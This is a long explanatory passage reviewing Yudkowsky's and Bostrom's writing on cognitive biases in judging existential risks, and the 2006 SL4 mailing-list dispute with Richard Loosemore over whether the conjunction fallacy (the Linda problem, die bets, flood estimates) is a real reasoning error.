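In the bias chapter, Yudkowsky applied the psychology of error to dangers that could kill everyone. Bostrom, who edited the book with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, had already touched on the subject in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He listed ways humanity might end and asked how well people were likely to judge them.

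### A danger with no survivors

People learn to manage most dangers by trial and error. After car crashes, for example, engineers study the wrecks and make later cars safer. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn from extinction this way, and that no one can look back on the extinction of their own species. He thought people might find it hard to take the danger of extinction seriously because they had never seen it happen.

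Bostrom thought humanity's survival so far was weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose disasters wipe out life on nearly every planet like ours before anyone intelligent evolves. People on the few planets that escape will still look back on an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if such disasters were rare. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the record is little help in working out which kind of universe we live in. This argument needs enough planets for some to escape by luck, and Bostrom admitted that nobody had a settled method for such reasoning. It is also a point about logic, so it would hold even for someone with no psychological biases.

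The betting markets that Hanson had proposed to the Extropians also don't work for extinction. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that only a fool would bet on extinction, since nobody could collect.

Bostrom's main psychological suggestion was that fiction skews people's sense of which futures are likely. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, which need a plot. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out, with no warning and no successor. Heroes who fight off an army of robots are more fun to watch, even if their story is much less probable. He called this error the "good-story bias". He thought anyone who suspected themselves of it should give more probability to dull ways for the world to end and less to exciting ones, and perhaps raise their estimate of the total risk. He introduced the idea with the word "suppose" and had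 no experiment to support it.

Bostrom noted that about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, which suggests that people underrate the risks to themselves. But he also cited one recent study that found the public overestimated many common threats to their health, and another that found their estimates fairly rational. He warned that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would need careful handling before anyone applied it to existential risks.

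### What people remember

Yudkowsky was more willing to apply it. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, published in 2008, usually describes a mental shortcut, reports some experiments, and then suggests how the shortcut affects judgments about catastrophe. The experiments are about things like floods and oil-soaked birds, so the conclusions about catastrophe depend heavily on the last step.

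He starts with availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many people died from various causes. Respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about sixteen times as many. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

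Many people who live near floods likewise refuse flood insurance, even when the government subsidises it so heavily that it costs far less than the expected damage. The geographer Robert Kates thought they were "prisoners of their experience", who took the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Dams can make this worse. They stop the small floods, so people feel safe and build on the plain. The rare flood that gets through then does so much damage that the average yearly damage goes up.

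Yudkowsky inferred that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The flood research fits this inference well, since it concerns people who have seen small disasters and have to imagine a larger one. But Lichtenstein's participants generally overestimated rare causes of death, especially those that made the news. Many films depict extinction, so availability could also lead people to overestimate its risk. Nobody had run an experiment to settle whether availability raises or lowers their estimates.

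### The drawbridge

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was easy to predict. Yudkowsky's main example is an experiment based on a real lawsuit. Kamin and Rachlinski (*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour tape, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. Hiring an operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost the city $100,000, and a flood the operator could have prevented would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%.

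One group of 25 students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened. Six of them (24%) voted to hire an operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence at a trial. By then the city had decided against an operator, and in the bridge's first winter the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told the students to consider only what the city could have known beforehand, but 29 of them (57%) found the city negligent. The judge also asked about half of this group to imagine how things might have turned out differently, but 56% of those students still found the city negligent.

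It is reasonable to raise your estimate of the risk after a flood. Suppose you think the yearly chance of a flood is either 5% or 15%, and that these are equally likely, so your overall estimate is 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as probable if the higher figure is right, so your estimate should rise to 12.5%. But it is a mistake to blame the city for not using 12.5% before the flood, when it didn't yet have that evidence.

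Kamin and Rachlinski also suggested that the first group may have been the one that was wrong, because people may underestimate the likelihood of events that haven't happened yet. This explanation would be more alarming for anyone worried about unprecedented disasters.

Yudkowsky used hindsight bias to explain why preventing a disaster takes more work than it seems to afterward. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold, and there had been warning signs of trouble with the seals. Nobody knew beforehand which warning mattered, so preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious, even though in hindsight it seems that someone only had to fix the seals.

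He then followed the essayist Nassim Taleb, who argued that people who think the past was predictable expect the future to be predictable too. This leaves them exposed to rare and enormous events, which Taleb calls Black Swans. For example, an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and otherwise loses $1,000 will lose $10.20 on average, but someone who tries it 24 times has a 62% chance of never seeing a loss. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had $4.7 billion of its own money and had borrowed $125 billion. The fund then lost more than $500 million in one day, when the markets behaved in a way that was almost impossible according to its historical model.

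The students in the drawbridge experiment misjudged what the city could have foreseen, but nobody tested whether this would make them prepare badly for the next disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski expected roughly the opposite, that people who fear a lawsuit will spend too much on safety if juries punish them for dangers that are obvious only in hindsight. Fear of lawsuits can't protect anyone against extinction, since there would be no jury afterwards, so Yudkowsky's conclusion may still be right for the largest risks.

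### Seven steps and seven dangers

Yudkowsky also argued that people are too optimistic about plans that need several things to go right, and too relaxed about dangers that could come from several directions. The first case is a conjunction ("this and this and this") and the second a disjunction ("this or this or this"). If there are n independent events, each with probability p, then:

P(all of them happen) = pⁿ

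P(at least one of them happens) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a plan has seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If there are seven dangers, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of escaping all of them is also 48%, so the chance that at least one occurs is 52%.

These figures come from an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which Tversky and Kahneman used to explain the error in their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Participants chose which of two events to bet on. Most preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most also preferred the half-red bag to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the number they are given, 90% or 10%,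 and don't move far enough away from it. They expected people to make the same error about complicated systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does.

Yudkowsky called human extinction in the next century a "disjunctive event" because it could come from any of the dangers in the book, "or some other cause which none of us foresaw." He thought people would therefore tend to underestimate its probability. A list of alternatives also makes a poor prophecy, so a futurist will be tempted to tell one detailed story instead.

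The arithmetic is right, but the answer of 52% assumes that the dangers are independent. If all seven would occur together or not at all, perhaps because they all depend on whether governments cooperate, the chance of disaster is only 10%. If no two could occur together, it is 70%. The probability of each danger matters even more than whether they are independent, since seven dangers of 0.1% each can't add up to more than 0.7%. Extinction is disjunctive, which is a good reason to add up the dangers instead of looking only at the largest. But we can't work out the total from that, or from Bar-Hillel's bets, which show the direction of people's errors but not their size.

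Each route to extinction may also require several things to happen together. For an AI to kill everyone, someone has to build it, its goals have to be bad enough, and everyone has to fail to stop it. Someone who hears only about this route may overestimate its probability for the same reason that others underestimate the total probability of extinction.

Details can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Psychologists call the resulting error the conjunction fallacy, and Yudkowsky included its best-known demonstrations, a question about a woman called Linda and a bet on a die. He also described a study of business students about to fly to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, a second $13.90 for cover on both flights, and a third $7.44 for cover on the whole trip. The students offered less for policies that covered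 more, apparently because a particular flight is easier to picture than a trip.

Yudkowsky expected the same with catastrophes. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a Chinese attack with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) than for a defence against such an attack from anyone. He also warned about detailed reassurances, such as the claim that we needn't worry about nanotechnology because a UN commission will develop it first, stop it from spreading, and then build a shield against every kind of attack. If safety depends on five such claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. His warning is sound even if one doubts the psychology, because it follows from multiplying the probabilities.

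### Estimates, experts and films

At the start of the chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an explosive called Substance P that would destroy the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. The leading expert says that the signal would probably have to be about 4,000 terawatts. When asked for limits, the expert is 99% sure that the figure is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000, and calls ten terawatts "impossible". Yudkowsky thought that this range was likely to be too narrow, although the method sounds careful and, as he noted, the famous 1975 Reactor Safety Study used the same method to question experts about nuclear reactors.

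One reason is anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. Although they could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, the median estimate was 25% among those who had seen a low number (10 in the 1974 article, 15 in Yudkowsky's account) and 45% among those who had seen 65. The expert on Substance P gave a best guess first, and would probably work outwards from it and stop too soon.

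Another experiment in the 1974 article supports this criticism more directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to set a limit for each of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the true figure had only a 10% chance of falling beyond it. The true figure fell beyond the limit 24% of the time. A second group saw typical limits from the first group and estimated how likely the true figure was to fall beyond them. Their estimates averaged 34%, and it happened 26% of the time. So people were overconfident when they set the limits themselves, but slightly underconfident when they judged limits already set. Someone who wanted a better answer about Substance P could therefore start with a specific figure, such as ten terawatts, and ask how likely it was.

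Overconfidence is the other reason to doubt the expert. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produced in a year. Of 1,000 true answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Asking people for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values barely helped, since 38% of the answers still fell outside. In a second experiment, Alpert and Raiffa told people their scores and explained calibration to them at length. This reduced the misses from 34% to 19%, still far above the expected 2%.

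Experts did no better in the studies that Yudkowsky chose. Seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and all seven ranges missed it. Seven well-calibrated engineers would all miss only once in 128 times if their errors were independent, but these engineers were predicting the same embankment and may have shared a mistake. Doctors who were on average 88% sure that a patient with a cough had pneumonia were right less than 20% of the time.

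Students nearing the end of a thesis took 55 days on average to finish, 22 days longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case prediction.

Yudkowsky concluded that when an expert gives odds of a million to one without a reliable model or a record of similar cases, we should treat the odds as something like 20 to 1. He added that this wasn't an exact conversion, and that it doesn't apply to cases like lotteries, where the odds come from a calculation everyone can trust. The research gives good reason to doubt the million-to-one odds, but 20 to 1 is hard to defend as a general rule. If experts put the odds against each of a hundred unrelated doomsday theories at a million to one, and the true odds against each were 20 to 1, the chance that all hundred were false would be less than 1%. In many of these experiments, people were choosing between answers that were all quite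 plausible to begin with. An outlandish theory starts with a much lower prior, so an expert can be badly overconfident in dismissing it and still be right to dismiss it.

Yudkowsky also used anchoring to explain the influence of films, which he thought spoiled many discussions of the future. He complained that journalists writing about AI kept mentioning the *Terminator* films. They knew the films were fiction but seemed to treat them as something that had happened once and might happen again. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence" and noted that it was related to Bostrom's good-story bias. In one experiment, people estimated when Einstein first visited the United States after considering an obviously wrong year, such as 1215, which affected their answers as much as a plausible year did. This supports Yudkowsky's case, because it shows that knowing something is absurd doesn't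 stop it from influencing us. But the participants had only seen one number and then estimated another. Nobody had shown people a film about killer robots and then asked them about AI, and such a film might make disaster seem more likely instead of less.

### Feelings about risks and numbers

In one study of the affect heuristic (judging things by how they make us feel), Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they would support buying airport safety equipment, on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives. The second version saves three fewer people, but 98% sounds excellent, while it is hard to say whether 150 is a lot.

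Feelings also lead people to mix up their judgments of risk and benefit. Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave participants information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that a technology was more useful than they had thought also judged it safer, though they had learned nothing about its safety. Those who learned that it was riskier judged it less useful. The link between the two judgments was stronger when people had to answer quickly. Financial analysts made a similar mistake with unfamiliar stocks, which they judged good or bad overall. With familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to pay more.

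Yudkowsky inferred that people who know little about a future technology but expect great things from it will think it is safe. He used himself as an example, since he had once expected more from AI than from any other technology and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After years of work on the details, he still expected the most from AI but also worried about it the most. This is one of his better-supported inferences, because the experiment was itself about technology and risk, and most people in 2006 knew very little about advanced AI. But the same mechanism would make someone who dislikes AI overestimate its dangers.

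Scope neglect affects how much people care about a problem, however likely they think it is. In the standard experiment, researchers told each group of people a different number of birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds, which the birds mistake for water. The researchers then asked how much people would pay in extra taxes for nets to cover the ponds.

| Birds saved each year | Average amount people would pay |
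|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

Survey respondents put a value only 10% higher on saving a hundred times as many birds. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), a new edition of a 1992 study, describes the survey. The oil company Exxon held the original copyright. Its tanker had caused a huge spill off Alaska in 1989, so it had an obvious interest in whether surveys like this could put a reliable price on dead birds.

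Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that picture makes them feel. The picture is the same however many birds there are. Others suggested that people pay for the satisfaction of doing good, or that they have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment" and offer it to whichever environmental cause comes up.

Research on risks to human life found similar results. When researchers made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600 times greater, the amount people would pay to reduce it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23, an average of about $4 more for each tenfold increase in risk. Yudkowsky concluded that a danger that could kill 100 million people doesn't move us ten times as much as one that could kill 10 million, and described the extra zero as something "for our eyes to glaze over".

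Extending scope neglect to human extinction is plausible, but the surveys asked how much people would pay, and someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to save 200,000. Each person also saw only one number of birds, so no individual judged 200,000 birds to be worth about the same as 2,000. And scope neglect can't make anyone underestimate the chance of extinction. At most, it could explain why people who accept the danger don't do more about it.

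Yudkowsky suspected that the idea of extinction also changes how people think, in a way that has little to do with arithmetic. He had met people who would never dream of hurting a child but responded to the idea of human extinction by saying that perhaps the species didn't deserve to survive. He thought they were reacting to the phrase, which they associated with novels and philosophy books, and had forgotten that it included their own families. He called this an anecdotal observation. He wrote that there was not yet any experimental research on the psychology of existential risks, and that there should be.

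### Smoke under the door

The last bias in the chapter comes from social psychology. In the 1960s Bibb Latané and John Darley left people in a room and let smoke come in under the door. People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time. If each person in a group had been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one of the three would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). People who sat with two assistants whom the researchers had told to ignore the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

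Each person in a group may leave the job to someone else. They may also be unsure whether there is an emergency, and look at the others to find out. But everyone tries to appear calm while looking, so they all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky preferred this second explanation for the smoke experiment, because even selfish people would want to escape from a fire.

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky why, if some existential risk was real, more people weren't doing something about it. He replied that everyone might be asking the same question while looking around to see what the others did. This is a fair warning against treating other people's inaction as proof of safety. But in the smoke-filled room experiment, everyone in the room had seen the smoke, and none of them knew more about it than the rest. With a technical danger, some of the calm people may be experts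 who have looked into it and found nothing to worry about, in which case their calm is evidence of safety. We can't determine from the experiment whether that is the case for a given risk.

Yudkowsky also listed other possible reasons for the lack of concern, drawn from the rest of the chapter. People may be overconfident, have no past extinctions to remember, or have seen too many films in which someone saves the world. These all explain why people might worry too little about a real danger. He could also have listed reasons people might worry too much, since vivid stories, dislike of a technology and loyalty to an opinion can all make a danger seem larger.

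### Dangerous knowledge

Yudkowsky warned that readers could misuse his chapter in this way. He based the warning on an experiment by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They found that students with strong opinions thought the arguments on their own side were better, even when asked to be objective. The students also spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked, and when they could choose what to read, they chose material that agreed with them. After reading a balanced set of arguments, they held their original opinions more strongly. The effects were greatest in students with the strongest opinions and in those who knew the most about politics, who had more material for counterarguments.

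Yudkowsky imagined a reader objecting that Taber and Lodge had predicted all of this and had simply found what they were looking for. He replied that, if so, he had harmed that reader by teaching them a new accusation to use against evidence they didn't like. He described the same danger under "evenness" in his list of virtues. It worried him enough that he deliberately put confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, before overconfidence in the chapter. Otherwise a reader might learn that experts are often wrong and remember it only when an expert disagreed with them.

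This warning also goes beyond the evidence. Taber and Lodge measured students' political knowledge, and didn't test whether learning about biases makes people worse at changing their minds. It is reasonable to guess that it does, since people can draw counterarguments from a list of biases as easily as from political knowledge. If that guess is right, a chapter that is mostly a list of biases could do some harm, even with a warning.

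Yudkowsky's other rule was to deal with the facts first. Before accusing someone of a psychological error, he thought, you should show that they have made an important factual one. If you can't find any, he asked, "what matters the psychology?" A critic might be right to call a novel about an asteroid strike gloomy and immature, but we would still have to study astronomy and the historical record to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth. Yudkowsky had in mind an argument by the journalist Joel Garreau, who seemed to think it more mature to expect machine intelligence to grow slowly than very fast. Yudkowsky replied that the speed was a technical question that psychology couldn't answer.

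Like the optimist in the chat room, someone who would predict disaster whether or not one was coming gives us no evidence by predicting it. But their bias doesn't make disaster any less likely, and we still need to look at their arguments because they may be good.

Yudkowsky thought accusations of bias were harder to abuse than older kinds of psychologising, because some of them bring the discussion back to the topic. To accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, you have to point to the details that make their story improbable, and they can then defend each one. Someone accused of scope neglect or bystander apathy has much less to respond to.

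Readers also have to trust the people who write about catastrophic risks. Researchers who wrote a reassuring paper may have looked a little harder for mistakes whenever their equations indicated danger, and nobody can see this in the finished version. Yudkowsky had no solution. He rejected the obvious one, stopping any project as soon as someone suggests that it might destroy the world, because then no scientist would ever raise the possibility.

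He also did not expect high stakes to make people think better. Experimenters had offered people in China the equivalent of three months' salary, and this did not remove the errors. He wrote that people don't make these mistakes on purpose, and that telling them humanity's survival depends on the answer doesn't teach them how to get it right.

Yudkowsky recommended that any committee on a possible physics disaster include someone who knows the research on bias and the history of errors in physics, such as the one in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction in one of the materials. He said that, for maximum safety, this person should also be a physicist, because he doubted that an expert on bias who couldn't read the equations could check the work of physicists who knew nothing about bias.

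In an August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky added that the same applied to people who worked on AI. Nobody had told him he needed to study bias when he took up AI, and he found the research only by chance. "Someone should have warned me, as I am warning you," he wrote, and he called for a curriculum for people who study existential risks. He left this passage out of the published chapter.

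## Is the conjunction fallacy a real error? The 2006 dispute on SL4

Members of SL4 saw part of the bias chapter a month before Yudkowsky announced it. On 3 May 2006 Bob Seidensticker asked him what he thought of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out the year before. Yudkowsky replied by pasting in his section on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone.

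He thought Kurzweil was honest and serious, but that the book had "far, far too many details to be true". Someone might build an AI by reverse-engineering the human brain, for example, but it is more probable that someone will build an AI by any method at all. Yudkowsky applied the same rule to himself. He suspected that Kurzweil hadn't read the research on bias, but he left this out of his criticism, since it gave him one more chance to be wrong. He also didn't blame Kurzweil for not knowing the research. He said he had become aware of it himself only in 2003, and had then thrown out all his earlier futurism. (His 2002 bibliography already listed Tversky and Kahneman, so he may have meant the year he began to take them seriously.)

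Richard Loosemore replied about two hours later. The argument that followed was mostly about a woman called Linda.

### Linda the bank teller

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 students which was more probable:

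- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be right if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 50 in every 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 40 of those are feminists, the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%.

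Tversky and Kahneman thought people were answering an easier question, about how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group. They called this the representativeness heuristic. When they asked other students to rank eight descriptions of Linda by resemblance, the average ranking almost exactly matched people's ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Loosemore's objections

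In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) argued that the students had understood the question better than the experimenters. People constantly fill in what a speaker leaves out. If a waiter offers you "coffee with milk, or coffee", you assume the second is black. In the same way, someone who sees the two statements about Linda will probably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. On that reading, the students' answer is correct, since 40 of the 50 bank tellers in the example are feminists and only 10 are not. Loosemore said the literal question would be bizarre in ordinary conversation, and that anyone who meant it would add that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

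This couldn't explain another experiment that Yudkowsky had posted, in which no one saw both statements. One group of students judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group judged the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave higher answers. Loosemore suggested that the first group didn't think of earthquakes, and tried but failed to remember an ordinary flood that had killed so many people. The second group, he thought, assumed that an earthquake could cause a flood and judged how likely a deadly earthquake was. He called this only an "existence proof" of another explanation, which someone would still have to test.

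His broadest objection was that Yudkowsky gave probability too large a role in thinking. He argued that people are bad at strict probability calculations because they are using other abilities that are usually far more useful. Kurzweil might be listing trends that supported one another, or several partly independent lines of argument. It would then be "churlish" to complain that Kurzweil hadn't multiplied their probabilities correctly.

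### Had anyone tested this?

Yudkowsky told Loosemore that this was an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" and that it had been "disconfirmed a dozen ways from Tuesday". He repeated these words in a longer reply on 25 August. Tversky and Kahneman had already raised the "not a feminist" reading themselves in the 1983 article that Yudkowsky took his figures from, and had tried several ways of preventing it.

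| What people had to do | Number of people | Share who favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet $10 on | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each, after taking several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

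The third version is close to the wording Loosemore said an experimenter should use. Most people still made the error, but far fewer than before, so his explanation may account for some of the original answers. Later researchers also got mixed results. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviewed attempts to block the "not a feminist" reading. One rewording cut the error from 75% to 21%, while another team's rewording showed none of the effects that the reading predicts. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimated that 20% to 50% of participants understand the question as Loosemore suggested. In one of the studies, 32 of 61 people broke the conjunction rule, but only 16 of those 32 had taken "bank teller" literally.

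Tversky and Kahneman's best evidence against Loosemore's reading comes from 103 doctors. In one problem, a patient had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. The doctors ranked the symptoms she might have, and most considered "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" more probable than "partial paralysis". Over five such problems, an average of 91% made this mistake. The instructions said a patient could have more than one symptom. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read the problems said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. When the experimenters showed another group of doctors their own errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

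Loosemore had identified a real weakness in the Linda problem, but people make the same error even when they clearly don't read the question the way he described. Yudkowsky could have shown him this briefly by mentioning the doctors.

### A bet on a die

Another experiment did without both Linda and the word "probable". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. You choose one of three sequences and win $25 if it appears on successive rolls:

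1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence, GRGRRR. That sequence is the first, RGRRR, with an extra G in front, so RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does. The first has about a 12.5% chance of appearing in 20 rolls, and the second about 8%. The extra G makes the second sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, and in a separate group of 50 people, 88% ranked it as the most representative of the three. After hearing why the first sequence was the better bet, 76% of the students agreed and switched.

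Yudkowsky included this experiment in his post of 3 May, among material he had cut from the chapter. Loosemore tried the problem and also chose GRGRRR. He explained that he had been in a hurry, had compared the proportions of green and red, and hadn't noticed that the first sequence was shorter. In August Yudkowsky correctly pointed out that Loosemore's answer was the standard result and his reason for it was the standard explanation, which made the admission awkward for Loosemore.

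In the published chapter, Yudkowsky put the bet back in. He also mentioned the "not a feminist" reading, which he had left out in May, and said the bet excluded it. Loosemore's criticism may well have prompted both changes. In the bet, the equivalent reading would be to take RGRRR as "RGRRR without a G before it", which is hard to imagine anyone doing when the rules specify what wins. The bet shows that people can make the error without misreading anything in that way, but it doesn't show what people had in mind when they read about Linda.

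Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite another possible misreading, in which people ignored the order of the colours and bet on the totals. The second option would then be the best, because the probability of two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for one green in five. This is possible, but the instructions repeatedly use the word "sequence".

For more evidence, the chapter refers readers to a 2002 paper by Ashley Sides and colleagues, who had people bet on future events. They worded the statements so that the shorter one was plainly part of the longer one. The error was as common with bets as with questions about probability. This supports Yudkowsky more strongly than the die does, because betting on future events is much closer to forecasting.

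### What "probable" means, and counting women

Hertwig and Gigerenzer raised an objection that Loosemore hadn't. They thought that many people don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense. If it meant something like "how many women like this are bank tellers", there would be no reason to describe Linda's student days, since you can tell that the first statement is more probable without the description. People assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so they look for a meaning that makes the description useful, such as "plausible".

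To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical. Fifteen of the 18 students made the usual error, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation.

They also asked people to imagine 200 women like Linda and estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 people made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the *probability* that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, 16 of 24 people made the error. The word "probability" therefore seems to make a large difference. This is good evidence that the 85% figure exaggerates how badly people reason about numbers. It is less reassuring about forecasts, because people who write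 about the future usually call something "likely" and seldom ask how many of 200 possible futures contain it.

The people in these studies saw both statements. Kahneman thought counting helped them notice that one group was part of the other, and expected the error to return if each person saw only one statement. He and Hertwig disagreed, so they designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) gave separate groups different descriptions and asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted them. Hertwig suspected some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed "bank tellers and *are* feminists", which he thought would remove the ambiguity. Kahneman predicted the new wording would make no difference.

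| Description | Average estimate, with one unrelated job also listed | Average estimate, with nothing else listed | Average estimate, with five unrelated descriptions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right when there were other descriptions to compare, and Hertwig was right when there were none, which neither had expected. Kahneman called the middle result a complete surprise and suggested that people think more carefully about a description when they see it alone. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only part of the explanation. He also pointed out that the unrelated descriptions had lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so an experimenter could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to list.

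### Was the flood an error?

Loosemore's explanation works much better for the flood experiment than for these results, where it fails because the word "feminist" doesn't tell anyone about a new way to become a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman reserved the word "fallacy" for people who compared both statements. They used "conjunction errors" when the answers came from separate groups, as in the flood experiment, where no student contradicted himself or herself.

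But there was still a mistake, because a flood "somewhere in North America" includes any flood caused by an earthquake. If the first group forgot about earthquakes, their estimate left out floods it should have included. Loosemore had described how the error might happen, but he hadn't shown that there wasn't one. His account does change what forecasters should do about it. They should ignore vivid details if those details make them overestimate, but try to think of more dangers if the details remind them of a real one they had overlooked.

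Yudkowsky returned to the subject on his blog in September 2007 with *Conjunction Fallacy*, which described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. A second group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave higher probabilities. Since the first group never saw the invasion mentioned, they can't have taken their question to mean "a break, but no invasion". This answers Loosemore's point about Linda but not his point about floods, because reading about Poland may have reminded the second group of a likely cause.

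The next day, Yudkowsky gave readers the kind of explanation he had refused to give Loosemore. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)*, he advised anyone who thought of another interpretation to ask how the experimenters had ruled it out. He called the fallacy "probably the single most questioned bias ever introduced" and said this was why it was now among the best replicated. Collins quotes this passage in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*.

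Researchers have continued to find the effect. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found it in judgments about how physical objects behave, where a philosopher had predicted that people wouldn't make such mistakes. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, call the effect reliable and systematic, but note that it occurs in more than 80% of judgments about some events and very rarely in judgments about others.

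Researchers still disagree about what the conjunction effect means. *The Conjunction Fallacy*, a paper in *Logique et Analyse* that predates the SL4 argument, denies that Tversky and Kahneman had shown that the answers about Linda were mistakes. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) defends a similar view by considering how learning changes people's uncertainty. The argument about "and" was still going in 2012, when Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi published a reply titled *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*. The effect is therefore much better established than any single explanation of it, and Yudkowsky was too confident when he wrote that the usual interpretation had been "nearly absolutely nailed down".

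Costello and Watts offer an explanation that neither side on SL4 considered. They think people follow probability theory but make random errors when recalling examples. Suppose that 5% of the women you remember are bank tellers and you misclassify one woman in ten. You will then count 14% as bank tellers on average, because most of your mistakes will involve women who aren't. If 4% are feminist bank tellers and you misclassify 15%, because you have to check two things, you will count about 18%. The rarer group looks larger, even though you are only counting. If this is right, Loosemore was wrong to doubt that thinking uses probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman could have explained some cases without resemblance.

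### Who counted as an expert?

Loosemore had objected to being told to read the literature. He said he had discussed these questions at length with the psychologist Mike Oaksford, and to a lesser extent with Nick Chater, and that both disagreed with Yudkowsky's analysis. He also named several other researchers, including Mellers. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, Oaksford and Philip Johnson-Laird, found no papers by either on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore didn't even know which field they were arguing about.

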